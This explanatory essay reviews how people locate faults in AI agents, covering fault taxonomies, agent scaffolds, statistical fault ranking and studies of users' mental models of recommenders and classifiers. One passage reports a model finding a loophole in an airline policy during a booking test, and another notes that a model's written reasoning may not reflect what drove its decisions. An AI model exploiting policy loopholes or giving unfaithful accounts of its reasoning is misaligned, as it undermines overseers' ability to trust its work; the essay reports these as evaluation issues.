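# How People Locate Faults in AI Agents, and How Much of the Agent's Reasoning They Must Understand

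## What is a fault in an AI agent, and what does it mean to locate one?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a sequence of actions toward a goal, choosing each one based on what it has observed so far. Agents play strategy games, fix software, answer customers and buy things on people's behalf. When an agent gets something wrong, the person relying on it usually sees only the result, such as a lost game, a patch that breaks a program or an order for the wrong item. Fault localization means tracing that result back to where the error began. The term comes from software engineering, where it mostly meant finding the defective line of a program. It fits AI agents less well, because no line of code specifies most of what they do.

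### Two forms of agent

Some agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) uses one that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which each side repeatedly buys buildings that produce troops. Neural networks score the agent's possible purchases, predict the state of the game after a given pair of moves, and estimate each side's chances from that state. The agent takes the 20 highest-scoring purchases, pairs each with the opponent's ten most promising replies, searches one level deeper with fewer options, and picks the purchase that does best against a strong opponent. Its reasoning, in a loose sense, is a tree of predictions, and a person who knows the game can identify a wrong one. In one branch, for example,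 the agent predicted that its opponent would have two troops of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent had only one building for that type and each building produces one troop a round.

Other agents have a large language model at their center. A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs a surrounding program, which developers call the scaffold or harness, to act on anything. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the user's request and a list of tools (a search engine, a payment form, a command line). When the model's output names a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the output marks the job as finished or the process reaches a limit. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates such an agent is evaluating the model and scaffold together.

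A run's trace is the record of its messages, actions, tool results and any written reasoning. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) divide each step of a coding agent's trace into a thought, a short statement of what the agent is doing, an action, and the observation the tool returns. The trace differs from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

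### Failure and fault

Programmers say "bug" for almost anything that goes wrong. Ammann and Offutt, in *Why Do We Test Software?*, the slides for the first chapter of their testing textbook, replace it with three more exact terms. A fault is a static defect in the software, an error is an incorrect internal state caused by the fault, and a failure is incorrect behavior visible from outside. In medical terms, the fault is the disease, the error is the high blood pressure a doctor measures, and the failures are the patient's complaints. Their code example is a function that should count the zeros in a list but wrongly starts at the second item. It correctly returns 1 for the list 2, 7, 0, but wrongly returns 0 for the list 0, 2, 7. The fault is present in both runs, but only the second list exposes it.

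*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the same chain for computing systems in general. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error that led to the failure. Under this definition, someone has to judge what the cause was. A fault may lie dormant until something activates it, and it may lie outside the system. The specification can also be at fault, so a system can do exactly what it specifies and still fail its users.

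An agent playing a strategy game has no specification for each move, so Khanna and colleagues use the user's judgment instead. They define a failure as a visible decision that is inadequate by that particular user's standards, even if the agent later recovers. A fault is erroneous reasoning by the agent, "ideally revealed to the users in the explanations". An explanation is whatever the system shows people about why it decided as it did, and explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that builds such displays. Localizing a fault means finding the component of the explanation that reveals the erroneous reasoning. Khanna and colleagues want users to look beyond failures because an acceptable decision may have been a lucky guess.

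Under this definition, a user locates a fault by pointing at part of the explanation, which identifies part of the agent only to the extent that the explanation is accurate and covers the relevant part. In the StarCraft study, the display matched the agent closely because it showed the agent's own search tree. But it showed only five of the 20 purchases the agent had searched, so users could not have located a false prediction in the other 15 branches. The definition also leaves out causes other than the agent's reasoning. This omission matters little for a self-contained game player but a great deal for an agent that depends on other people's websites.

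### Where a fault can sit

For language-model agents, the older, wider sense of "fault" is more useful: the underlying cause of a failure, wherever it lies. Roughly, the cause can be in any of these places.

| Place | What a fault there looks like |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The user's request or the developer's standing prompt is ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory |
| Model inference | The model has the information it needs and produces a wrong conclusion, an invented fact or an unsuitable action |
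| Scaffold | The program loses an earlier message, misreads the format of the model's output, repeats a step or stops too soon |
| Tool | A tool returns corrupted data, or does something other than what its description promises |
| Environment | A service is down, a file has changed, or a permission blocks the action |

Researchers classify agent faults in different ways. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, count the tool interface as one of seven layers of the harness. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) separates reasoning errors intrinsic to the model from faults in everything the model runs on. To keep the two apart, its experiments insert a fault into a tool, a handover between agents or a guardrail while keeping the model and task the same, and use a fault-free run of that task as the control.

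The share of faults found in each place depends on which records researchers examine. Chen and colleagues went through about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agents and classed 45.3% of them as concerning the harness. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, examined 385 faults from 40 code repositories and found that the most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in the outside software an agent depends on (21.9%). Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, put 57.1% of the bugs that developers described on the forum Stack Overflow in the "agent core", which excludes parts such as tools and memory. But 60.6% of those Stack Overflow bugs caused a crash, and an agent that buys the wrong thing without crashing raises no error message and probably seldom prompts a bug report. When Shah and colleagues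 showed their list of fault types to 145 practitioners, the suggested additions included semantic failures. These counts are decent evidence that much can go wrong outside the model, but they are a poor guide to how often the model's own inferences are at fault.

A fault in the scaffold can easily look like a fault in the model. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its answers had grown worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers, and shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from an idle session. A bug made that code clear reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful, repeated itself and chose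 odd tools. Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

### An invented example: a ticket for the wrong day

Suppose a woman asks an agent for one theater seat on Friday, June 5. A few messages later she changes her mind and asks for Friday, June 12. The agent reports that it has bought the ticket, and the ticket turns out to be for June 5. At least three different faults could have produced that booking:

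- The model had both messages in its input and went by the earlier one.
- The scaffold had shortened the conversation to save space, and its summary kept the original date and lost the correction. The model inferred correctly from what it had.
- The model requested June 12. That evening had sold out, and the booking tool substituted another Friday and returned the word "confirmed" without a date.

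The agent's written reasoning may contain the same sentence, that the user wants June 5, whether the fault was in the inference or in the scaffold. To tell the two apart, someone has to check whether the text the model received at that step included the correction. The scaffold fault may also have been dormant in hundreds of earlier runs because nobody had changed a date halfway through a long conversation.

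If the tool swapped the date, the agent's reasoning up to the purchase was sound, and on a strict reading of Khanna and colleagues' definition it contains no fault. One could object that the agent should have checked the date before reporting success, in which case its inference was faulty. People who examine real traces also disagree about such cases.

### Noticing, locating, explaining, repairing

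The woman notices the failure when she looks at her ticket, but she has not yet located the fault. Once it is located, someone would still have to explain and repair it. *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) distinguishes these steps for ordinary software. Localization is identifying the program statements responsible for a failure, understanding is finding the root cause, and correction is working out how to change the code. The paper criticizes the builders of localization tools for assuming that a programmer who sees the faulty line will immediately understand what is wrong with it. In its study of 34 developers, a tool that ranked suspicious lines helped the more experienced ones find an easy fault faster but did not help them with a harder one.

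With agents, finding the responsible step may also not be enough to repair the fault. Chen and colleagues point out that often nothing explicitly connects that step in the trace to the code, prompt or tool description that shaped it. In the ticket example, the trace would show the request for June 5, but the summarizing rule that lost the correction is in a source file.

### Who is looking, and who knows what is right

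Khanna and colleagues write with a person in mind whom they call Pat, who knows a field well but has no training in AI. Pat might be a test pilot deciding when a human should override an automated airplane, or a caregiver deciding whether to follow a system's advice about a grandparent. Pat cannot rebuild the agent, and wants to locate a fault in order to predict in which other situations it will matter, while a developer wants to know which part to change.

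These aims affect what counts as a location. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) argue in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* that whether a fault is "localizable" depends on how a person can correct it. For a programmer, the location is missing or incorrect code. For someone who can only teach a spam filter by example or by rule, it may be a missing rule or too few training examples. By the same logic, the ticket buyer might be content with "it loses corrections in long conversations", since that is enough to make her start a new conversation the next time she changes a date. This belief is part of her mental model, the picture of how the system works that she uses to predict and interpret its behavior.

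Pat and the developer both need what testers call an oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior. The oracle can be a formal specification, an earlier version of the program or, for some faults, whether the program crashes. When none of these is adequate, a person has to judge, and with AI systems it often has to be a particular person. In an example from Groce and colleagues, only the owner of an inbox can say whether a message is in the right folder. Khanna and colleagues say Pat is in the same position, because nobody else knows how this airplane or this grandparent behaved in the circumstances, and because more than one response might have turned out well. People quickly tire of judging test cases. Groce and colleagues cite work with spreadsheet users which suggests that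 they will judge only a few, perhaps fewer than ten.

Faults are easier to detect in coding agents, because automatic tests can show whether a patch works. But the tests check only the finished patch, so they don't show which of the agent's steps went wrong. A test's definition of a correct result can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the one specified in the test.

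Studies of how well people locate faults mostly use recall and precision. Recall is the share of the real faults that a person reports, and precision is the share of the person's reports that are real faults. If a run contains four faults and someone reports ten problems, two of them real, recall is 50% (2/4) and precision is 20% (2/10). Both require a list of the real faults, and therefore an oracle. Khanna and colleagues used these measures to compare people working with and without a review procedure. They built their list from predictions that were objectively wrong, such as that a base's health would go up over time, which the game does not allow. A legal but unwise purchase would be much harder to put on such a list.

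## Why would locating a fault require understanding how the agent reasons?

Khanna and colleagues write that locating a fault in an AI agent requires a person to have "at least a partial understanding of how the AI agent reasons". They state this in a review of earlier work but don't argue for it, and then discuss how explainable AI might supply the understanding. Their experiment doesn't test the claim either, because all the participants saw the same display of the agent's reasoning, and there was no comparison group without one.

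The argument for this claim is probably that results alone don't identify a fault, since many different faults can produce the same failure and bad reasoning can produce a good result. To tell the possible faults apart, a person would therefore need to know something about what happened between the agent's input and its action.

### One move, several possible faults

Suppose an agent plays a simple war game. For each move m available in situation s, it predicts the resulting position, T(s, m), and then estimates its chance of winning from there, V(T(s, m)). It makes the move with the highest estimate.

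Suppose it can attack or hold. In reality an attack would leave it with two troops against six and a 15% chance of winning, while holding would leave five against five and a 50% chance. So it should hold. Here are four versions of the agent, all of which assess holding correctly:

| Version | Predicted position after an attack | Estimated chance of winning after an attack | Estimate for holding | Move |
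|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2 against 6 | 15% | 50% | Hold |
| Prediction fault | 6 against 2 (wrong) | 85% (right for that position) | 50% | Attack |
| Valuation fault | 2 against 6 | 85% (wrong) | 50% | Attack |
| Both faults | 6 against 2 (wrong) | 15% (wrong for that position) | 50% | Hold |

The second and third versions make the same losing move and attach the same number, 85%, to it. They differ only in the position they predict, so someone who sees just the move and the number can't tell which fault is present.

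The difference matters to anyone deciding when to override the agent. With the prediction fault, the agent overestimates what its attacks will achieve but evaluates positions already on the board correctly. With the valuation fault, it will go wrong whenever a move leaves it outnumbered, whether it attacks or retreats.

The fourth version makes the right move because its two errors cancel out. Its result is as good as the sound version's, and will be until a situation comes up in which only one of the errors applies. Khanna and colleagues are concerned about lucky guesses like this one. They add that a user may also need to know the reasons behind a decision for ethical or legal purposes, such as defending against a malpractice suit.

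More observation could separate the versions. If someone offers the agent a retreat that would leave it outnumbered, the version with only the valuation fault will take it and the version with only the prediction fault will not. But a person is much more likely to think of this test if they already know that the agent predicts first and values second.

More observation also doesn't always help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone cannot reveal both what someone wants and how well they plan. A player who wants to win and always picks the best move behaves exactly like one who wants to lose and always picks the worst. They also show that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't determine which is right, so one has to add assumptions that no observation supplies. Their subject is human preferences,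 so the result applies to an agent's predictions and valuations only by analogy. People can also sometimes record an AI agent's intermediate values, which they can't do with a human player.

How much such records help is something researchers have measured for language-model agents. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three systems. Experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, here meaning the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. An automated diagnoser, itself built on a language model, then had to name both from the trace:

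| What the diagnoser could see | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the components | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The inputs are the texts each component received before it acted. In the theater ticket example, they would show whether the user's change of date ever reached the model. The second row comes closest to testing partial understanding, because the diagnoser in that row had everything the components received and produced, but lacked the description of which components there were, what prompts and tools they had, and how the code connected them.

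The diagnoser was a program, so the figures don't directly measure how well people locate faults. Knowing what happened between input and action evidently helps a great deal, but even with the full record this diagnoser named the wrong step in seven runs out of ten.

### What "partial" can mean

In the war game, a person has to know that the agent predicts what will happen before it judges how good the outcome is, and that "6 against 2" is a forecast of troops while 85% is a chance of winning. They also need some idea of which numbers are plausible. A good player already knows that a weak force that attacks a strong one seldom ends up ahead, and that a side outnumbered three to one seldom wins. Nobody needs to know the weights of the agent's neural networks, the millions of numbers that training has set.

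The StarCraft agent that Khanna and colleagues studied had a fault of this kind. Its display showed a better than 99% chance of winning if it bought one marine, a type of soldier, and a 0.1% chance if it bought two. Purchases this similar can't have opposite results, so the network had probably reversed the probabilities. To see this, a participant needed to know what the percentages stood for and that similar purchases should lead to similar outcomes. None of the participants had taken a class in AI, and the researchers spent 30 to 40 minutes teaching them the game and the display.

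This kind of understanding lets a person trace a fault to one of the agent's stages, but no further. They can tell that the valuation is wrong, but not why the network produces that value. A user deciding when to override the agent may not care why, but a developer who has to retrain the network will.

In a language-model agent, the stages a person can learn are mostly those of the scaffold, the program around the model. The scaffold assembles text, the model produces output from it, and tools return results. If the agent loses a correction, a user who knows that the program summarizes long conversations can suspect that the summary left it out. The model's own inference is harder to divide into stages because it contains no labeled quantity like "predicted position". The model may write out its reasoning, but that text may not accurately record what drove the decision.

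### Locating faults from behavior alone

A serious objection is that software testers have long found faults by methods that don't require understanding how a system reasons, and some of those methods work on AI systems.

Groce and colleagues treat a text classifier, a program that sorts messages by topic, as a black box and help its user decide which outputs to check. One of their methods starts with the messages for which the classifier's confidence is lowest. Another starts with those least like the examples it learned from, and a third with those that contain the fewest informative words. The researchers tested the methods on 48 people, none of them computer science majors. In each session, a participant had ten minutes to look for mistakes among 200 messages, 30 of which the classifier had misfiled. Participants found an average of 6.5 mistakes without help, 12.2 with the confidence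 method, and 10.3 and 10.0 with the other two.

The confidence method misses cases where the classifier is confidently wrong. For example, the classifier filed a message asking about the Mission Aviation Fellowship under computers instead of religion. With the confidence method, 9 of 24 participants caught the error, compared with 19 of 23 using the method based on informative words.

These methods can even provide some information about causes. When Groce and colleagues corrected a misfiled message and retrained the classifier, similar messages were about twice as likely as randomly chosen ones to change from wrong to right. So a cluster of similar failures behaves somewhat like a single fault, because one correction tends to repair much of it. A user who only wants to know when to rely on the classifier can use "short messages without telling keywords" as the fault's location.

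The other method, spectrum-based fault localization, comes closer to naming a part of the system. A tester runs a program many times, notes which parts ran each time and whether the run succeeded, and ranks the parts by how strongly they go with failure. One common formula for the ranking is the Ochiai score:

score = a / √((a + b) × (a + c))

Here a is the number of failed runs that include the part, b the number of failed runs that don't, and c the number of successful runs that do. A part that appears in every failed run and no successful one scores 1, and a part that appears in no failed run scores 0.

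Suppose the ticket-buying agent runs ten times and buys a ticket for the wrong date in four of them:

| Step | Failed runs with the step (of 4) | Successful runs with the step (of 6) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the conversation | 4 | 1 | 4/√(4 × 5) = 0.89 |
| Call the model to choose a date | 4 | 6 | 4/√(4 × 10) = 0.63 |
| Retry the payment | 2 | 1 | 2/√(4 × 3) = 0.58 |
| Ask the user to confirm the date | 1 | 5 | 1/√(4 × 6) = 0.20 |

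Summarizing comes out on top, and nobody had to know what a summary is for.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to systems of several language-model agents. The method reruns each failed task 20 times, uses a language model to turn the logs into a list of who did what and with what result, and ranks those entries with a more elaborate formula. In one example, a system had to find the volume of a fish bag, as calculated in a student paper about feeding a dragon. It failed because it searched the web with a poor description. A language model that read the log blamed a later step, where the words "file not found" appeared. Comparing the reruns pointed to the search instead, because the failed ones tended to repeat the poor search and the successful ones used a better one.

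Over 184 failed runs, the top-ranked action was the right one 29% of the time, and the agent that took it was the right one 58% of the time. Picking an action at random would have been right 14% of the time, and the plain Ochiai score was right 22% of the time. A language model reading the logs reached 20% at best, even when given the correct answer to the task. That model was GPT-4o, which is now old, so the comparison may not hold for a current one. The answers that Ge and colleagues scored against are also in some doubt. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* examined the same 184 runs, whose logs record only what the agents produced, and found that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably identify the cause from those logs. Still, counting, which involves no view about how the agents reason, did better here than reading the logs.

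### What a ranking leaves open

A ranking shows where failures cluster, but different faults can produce the same cluster. For example, the ticket agent's summaries might be fine, but the model might tend to overlook corrections in long conversations. The scaffold summarizes only long conversations, so the summarizing step would still appear in the same runs and still score 0.89. To find out which fault is present, someone has to open a failed run and check whether the summary contains the new date.

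The war-game agent is a harder case. It predicts and values at every turn, so both stages appear in every game, failed or successful. Then b is zero, and the formula reduces to the square root of the share of games lost. If the agent loses four games in ten, both stages score 0.63, whichever of them is at fault. The ranking could separate them if it counted results, such as "predicted 6 against 2", instead of stages, and Ge and colleagues do include the result of each action in their counts. But then someone has to record the intermediate results, and the original argument was that this information is necessary.

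*Interaction Pattern-Based Fault Localization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Duminică, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, ranks short sequences of steps from 186 runs of a coding system on a single repair task, 71 of which failed. The top sequence, with a score of 0.79, was a request, a plan, an action and a failed check. Runs with a failed check unsurprisingly tend to fail. Both successful and failed runs reached the function that needed repair, so the ranking showed which runs went wrong but not which line was at fault.

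Duminică presents the rankings as a starting point for debugging, and they may well be a good one. A language model used as a judge labeled the top-ranked sequence as containing the original mistake in 27 of 42 failed runs, compared with none of 42 randomly chosen stretches. There were no human labels to check the model's labels against.

Studies suggest that programmers also use a ranking as a starting point. Parnin and Orso looked at ten developers who had clicked on the faulty line in a ranked list. Only one stopped using the tool there. The others continued for another ten minutes on average, so seeing the line was apparently not enough for them to recognize the fault. But one of their observations favors rankings. Several developers who worked without the list got rid of the failure by adding code that bypassed the fault instead of fixing it, and nobody who fixed that program with the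 list did this.

In *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, Xia, Bao and colleagues got a much better result for rankings in a study of 36 professional developers and 16 real bugs. Developers took 26 minutes on average to find and fix a bug without a ranked list, 16 minutes when the faulty line was sixth to tenth on the list, and 11 minutes when it was in the top five. The researchers set these positions themselves, so the study measures how much a good ranking helps, not whether a tool can produce one. The participants also had three or four years of experience and could read the code, so they could use their own understanding to judge the lines on the list.

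Neither kind of study quite refutes Khanna and colleagues. The people who tested the classifier knew little about how it worked, but they found failures, and Groce and colleagues say that their methods "do not attempt to localize the faults they reveal". The programmers did locate faults, but they understood how programs work.

Even if a program located the faults, a person would have to check most of its answers at the accuracies reported so far, and checking an answer takes much the same understanding as finding it.

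### How far the claim depends on the definition

Khanna and colleagues treat a fault as erroneous reasoning. If so, their claim that locating a fault requires understanding the agent's reasoning is nearly true by definition, and hardly any experiment could count against it. For example, a person can't recognize "6 against 2" as a bad forecast without knowing that it is a forecast. The exceptions are people who point to the right place by luck or because a tool flagged it.

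Under the wider definition, which includes causes outside the agent's reasoning, the claim is false in some cases. When a payment service is down, the error message may be enough to locate the fault. When a booking tool swaps one date for another, a person has to compare what the agent requested with what the tool did. That requires knowing how the system around the model works, but very little about the model's reasoning.

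*Seeing the Whole Elephant* defines the decisive step as the point of no return, without reference to the agent's reasoning. In principle, someone could find that step by rerunning the agent from each step in turn, without knowing how the agent works. But the paper adds that if a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, the miss is the decisive step. To apply this rule, a person has to know what each component was supposed to do, which takes some understanding of the system.

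Even where locating a fault doesn't strictly require understanding the agent's reasoning, doing without that understanding takes a lot of time and data. Statistical methods need many runs and a verdict on each one. Ge and colleagues' method took an average of 105 minutes to diagnose a single failure. A caregiver deciding whether to follow a system's advice about a grandparent has only one case, can't rerun it, and may never learn whether the advice was right.

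Behavioral methods are also weakest in situations unlike any that the testers have tried. Someone who knows that the war-game agent gives too much weight to being outnumbered can predict a bad retreat before the agent has ever made one. It is an empirical question whether users who understand an agent better actually make better predictions of this kind, and how much they would have to understand.

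## How much understanding is enough?

Most of the direct evidence comes from three experiments that a group based at Oregon State University published between 2012 and 2015. The group studied music recommenders and a program that sorts messages, which are much simpler than current agents. The researchers could write down exactly how each one reached its predictions. The experiments show that ordinary users can learn in half an hour a good deal about how such a system works. The evidence that this knowledge makes them better at correcting the system's mistakes is weaker.

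### Knowing how to use a system and knowing how it works

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of mental model. A functional model covers how to use a system, while a structural model also covers how and why it works. For example, someone with only a functional model of a computer will be stuck when it fails to turn on.

A functional model of the theater-ticket agent might be "tell it the date and it buys the ticket". Knowing that the program summarizes long conversations is part of a structural model.

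Functional knowledge can still be useful while a system is working. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, people played a word-guessing game with an AI partner, and players with higher win rates estimated its abilities more accurately. A player could presumably learn which words are in the partner's vocabulary without learning how it picks them.

### A fifteen-minute lesson

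The 2012 experiment used AuPair, an internet radio service that the researchers built. A user started a station by naming an artist, then rated songs or told the station to prefer or avoid certain descriptions. The 62 participants, only one of whom knew any computer science, took a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. About half of them, chosen at random, spent another 15 minutes learning how the recommender worked. Everyone learned that AuPair looks for similar artists, for example, but only that half learned that it compares the words people use to describe each artist and gives more weight to distinctive words. Someone who knows this can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than "oldies".

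The researchers then measured the soundness, or accuracy, of each person's mental model. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions about which action would best achieve some goal. Each answer scored +1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, so totals could range from −24 to +24. Participants then used AuPair as they liked for five days and took the test again.

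The extra lesson improved scores, and the improvement lasted. The paper's test statistics imply that the group with the lesson scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher on the first day and just under 1 higher on the last. Using the radio for five days did not significantly improve either group's score, but it did make the group without the lesson more confident. Their average confidence in their account of the system rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost level with the 5.3 of the group with the lesson.

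Whether the lesson helped anyone fix their station is much less clear. People who took it were not significantly more satisfied with the songs, and soundness at the end of the study explained only 2% of the variation in satisfaction. People who improved more between the two tests were more likely to say that adjusting the radio had been worth the effort, but this explained only 7% of the variation. Among people who had taken the lesson, those who improved more also made more adjustments and checks (a correlation of 0.39), but there was no such relation in the other group (0.01).

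Perhaps the adjustments improved people's understanding, instead of the other way round. Kulesza and colleagues reply that the group without the lesson should then have learned from its adjustments too. Their reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because people may need some idea of the structure before they can learn from trying things out. The study also had no list of real faults, because only the listener could say whether a song was a bad choice. The researchers measured satisfaction and effort instead, so nobody knows what share of the recommender's faults each person found.

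### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

Explanations can be inaccurate or incomplete, and designers often treat these as the same flaw. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) call an explanation sound to the extent that what it says about the system is true, and complete to the extent that it describes the whole system. Replacing a complicated calculation with a simple rule makes an explanation less sound, while showing only part of the real calculation makes it less complete. By these definitions, the StarCraft display that showed five of the agent's 20 purchases was sound but incomplete.

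The 2013 experiment varied the two separately, again with music. The new recommender first searched the records of about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose tastes best matched the user's, and selected other artists those listeners played. Then 100 decision trees, each a short series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, voted on whether the user would like each song. Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to up to eight recommendations, read explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had picked each song.

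| Explanation | Why this song | What else people saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete (4 people) | A sample of the real trees | All 15 similar listeners, the system's confidence, a flow chart of the whole process | Three of the four highest scores |
| Medium on both (5 people) | One tree that approximated the 100 | Ten listeners, confidence | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| Sound but incomplete (4 people) | A sample of the real trees | Five listeners | Among the lowest scores |
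| Complete but unsound (4 people) | A single test on one feature | All 15 listeners, confidence, the flow chart | Second-highest average, least trust |

Each person's score is the number of correct statements they made about the recommender minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The best score was 8.4. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. They describe the study as qualitative, and with only four or five people in each group, the result is suggestive at best. Still, it makes sense for fault localization, since a person with even a rough account of every stage can match each fault to a stage.

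Rough accounts can reduce trust, though. The three lowest trust ratings came from the group whose explanations named only one feature. One of these participants couldn't understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness and never energy "or like, anything else". The participant had correctly noticed a fault, but it was in the explanation, not the recommender.

All 17 participants also thought the recommender had information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a full list of its inputs. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the computer took lyrics into account. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, address the same kind of mistake, in which people infer things that an explanation never stated. They propose pairing explanations so that one makes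 up for what people misread in the other.

### Correcting a classifier through its explanation

The third experiment came closest to measuring whether users could repair a system. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, in this experiment hockey and baseball. Its explanations were meant to be sound and complete without overwhelming people. Users could edit the explanations by adding or removing a word, or by dragging a bar to change how strongly a word counted towards a topic, and they could undo any change.

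The classifier used a method called naive Bayes, which is simple enough to explain in full. It multiplies two things:

odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × (the combined evidence of the words)

Suppose a user has filed 30 messages under hockey and 10 under baseball. A new message has one informative word, which is twice as common in baseball messages as in hockey messages. The odds of hockey are 30/10 × 1/2 = 1.5, or a 60% chance, so the program files the message under hockey. It does so because the hockey folder has more messages, but a user who knows only that the program looks at words will search the message for a hockey word and find none.

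Of the 77 participants, 40 had the explanations and the editing tools. The other 37 could correct the classifier only by putting messages in the right folder. Everyone started with ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible. In a test afterwards, they had to say how a similar classifier would sort 12 short messages, and why.

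People with the explanations scored 15.8 out of 24 on average, against 10.4 for the others. Most of the gap came from questions about words with no obvious link to a topic, where the averages were 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8. But only the group with explanations had a sheet of the classifier's important words during the test, so part of this gap may reflect looking things up. On folder size, which would have been harder to work out from the sheet, the group with explanations averaged 1.8 out of 8, against 0.6 for the others, and most people in both groups got none of those questions right. The explanation was complete, since it included a bar chart of folder sizes, but most users still had an incomplete understanding of the classifier.

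The group with explanations also ended up with better classifiers, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 on F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. People in that group sorted 47 messages on average instead of 182, and each of their actions improved the classifier about twice as much. But when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the sorted messages instead of a short list, the group without explanations did better, with 0.94 against 0.87. If examples are easy to get, a person can repair a classifier like this quite well without knowing what is wrong with it.

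These results don't establish that understanding caused the improvement. Across all 77 people, test scores and F1 had a modest correlation of 0.28. But one of the two groups had both higher test scores and better classifiers, so combining them could produce a correlation even if understanding made no difference within either group. The editing tools alone might account for the better classifiers. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging* also cites the 2012 study as evidence that people with better mental models control a system better, but in that study the amount people's mental models improved mattered, not how good they were.

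### Why more explanation can help less

A very full explanation makes people do more work, and they may focus on the wrong part. In the 2013 study, people who saw the real decision trees looked at the flow chart about half as often as those who saw the one-feature version (0.8 times versus 1.4). They kept going back to the trees, and asked for more information or expressed uncertainty about twice as often as everyone else. Fewer of them understood how the recommender chose artists, which the flow chart explained and the trees didn't.

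One remedy is to simplify the system instead of the explanation. EluciDebug's classifier did about as well with ten words as with 50, so the designers started it with ten and could show all of them. Nobody can simplify a large language model that much and keep its abilities.

Another remedy is to reveal the detail in stages. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a 2026 study, compared summaries with detailed explanations of the data behind an AI system. People who got all the detail at once did not consistently produce better critiques of the system than people who saw summaries. When people could open the detail step by step, they took in much more of it and reported about the same mental effort as those who saw summaries. Users liked the summaries because they were comfortable to read, but a comfortable summary can still leave out the part where the fault is.

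### Why people think they understand more than they do

People overestimate how well they understand even everyday devices such as zippers, so users may stop reading about a system before they know enough. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as a can opener, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They gave themselves lower ratings after trying to explain the mechanisms. The overestimation was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

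One likely reason is that people who can name a thing's parts feel that they know how the parts work together. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses another, which is that "How does this work?" can mean "How do I use it?" People may answer that easier question and so mistake a functional model for a structural one.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether AI explanations produce the same illusion. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with an AI system's estimate of the chance that the borrower would miss a payment. The explanations used Shapley values, which divide the difference between the estimate and the average risk, here 32%, among the facts about the borrower. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by seven percentage points. Each explanation covered a single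 borrower, and the same fact could count differently for another, so participants had to work out the general pattern themselves.

The study had 40 supervised participants and 107 online participants. In the online group, the explanations raised people's average rating of their own understanding from 4.33 to 4.75 out of 7. Participants then wrote how they thought the system worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. By the end, 63% of the supervised group and 72% of the online group had lowered their ratings. The supervised group answered an average of 2.85 questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

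The participants had learned a little. Writing an explanation lowered the supervised group's ratings, while the online group, who spent less time on every task, stayed confident until they saw their scores. This suggests that people looking for a fault can easily check their own account of the agent before trusting it, by predicting what the agent will do in a new case. It also means that a survey in which users say an explanation helped them understand is weak evidence that it did.

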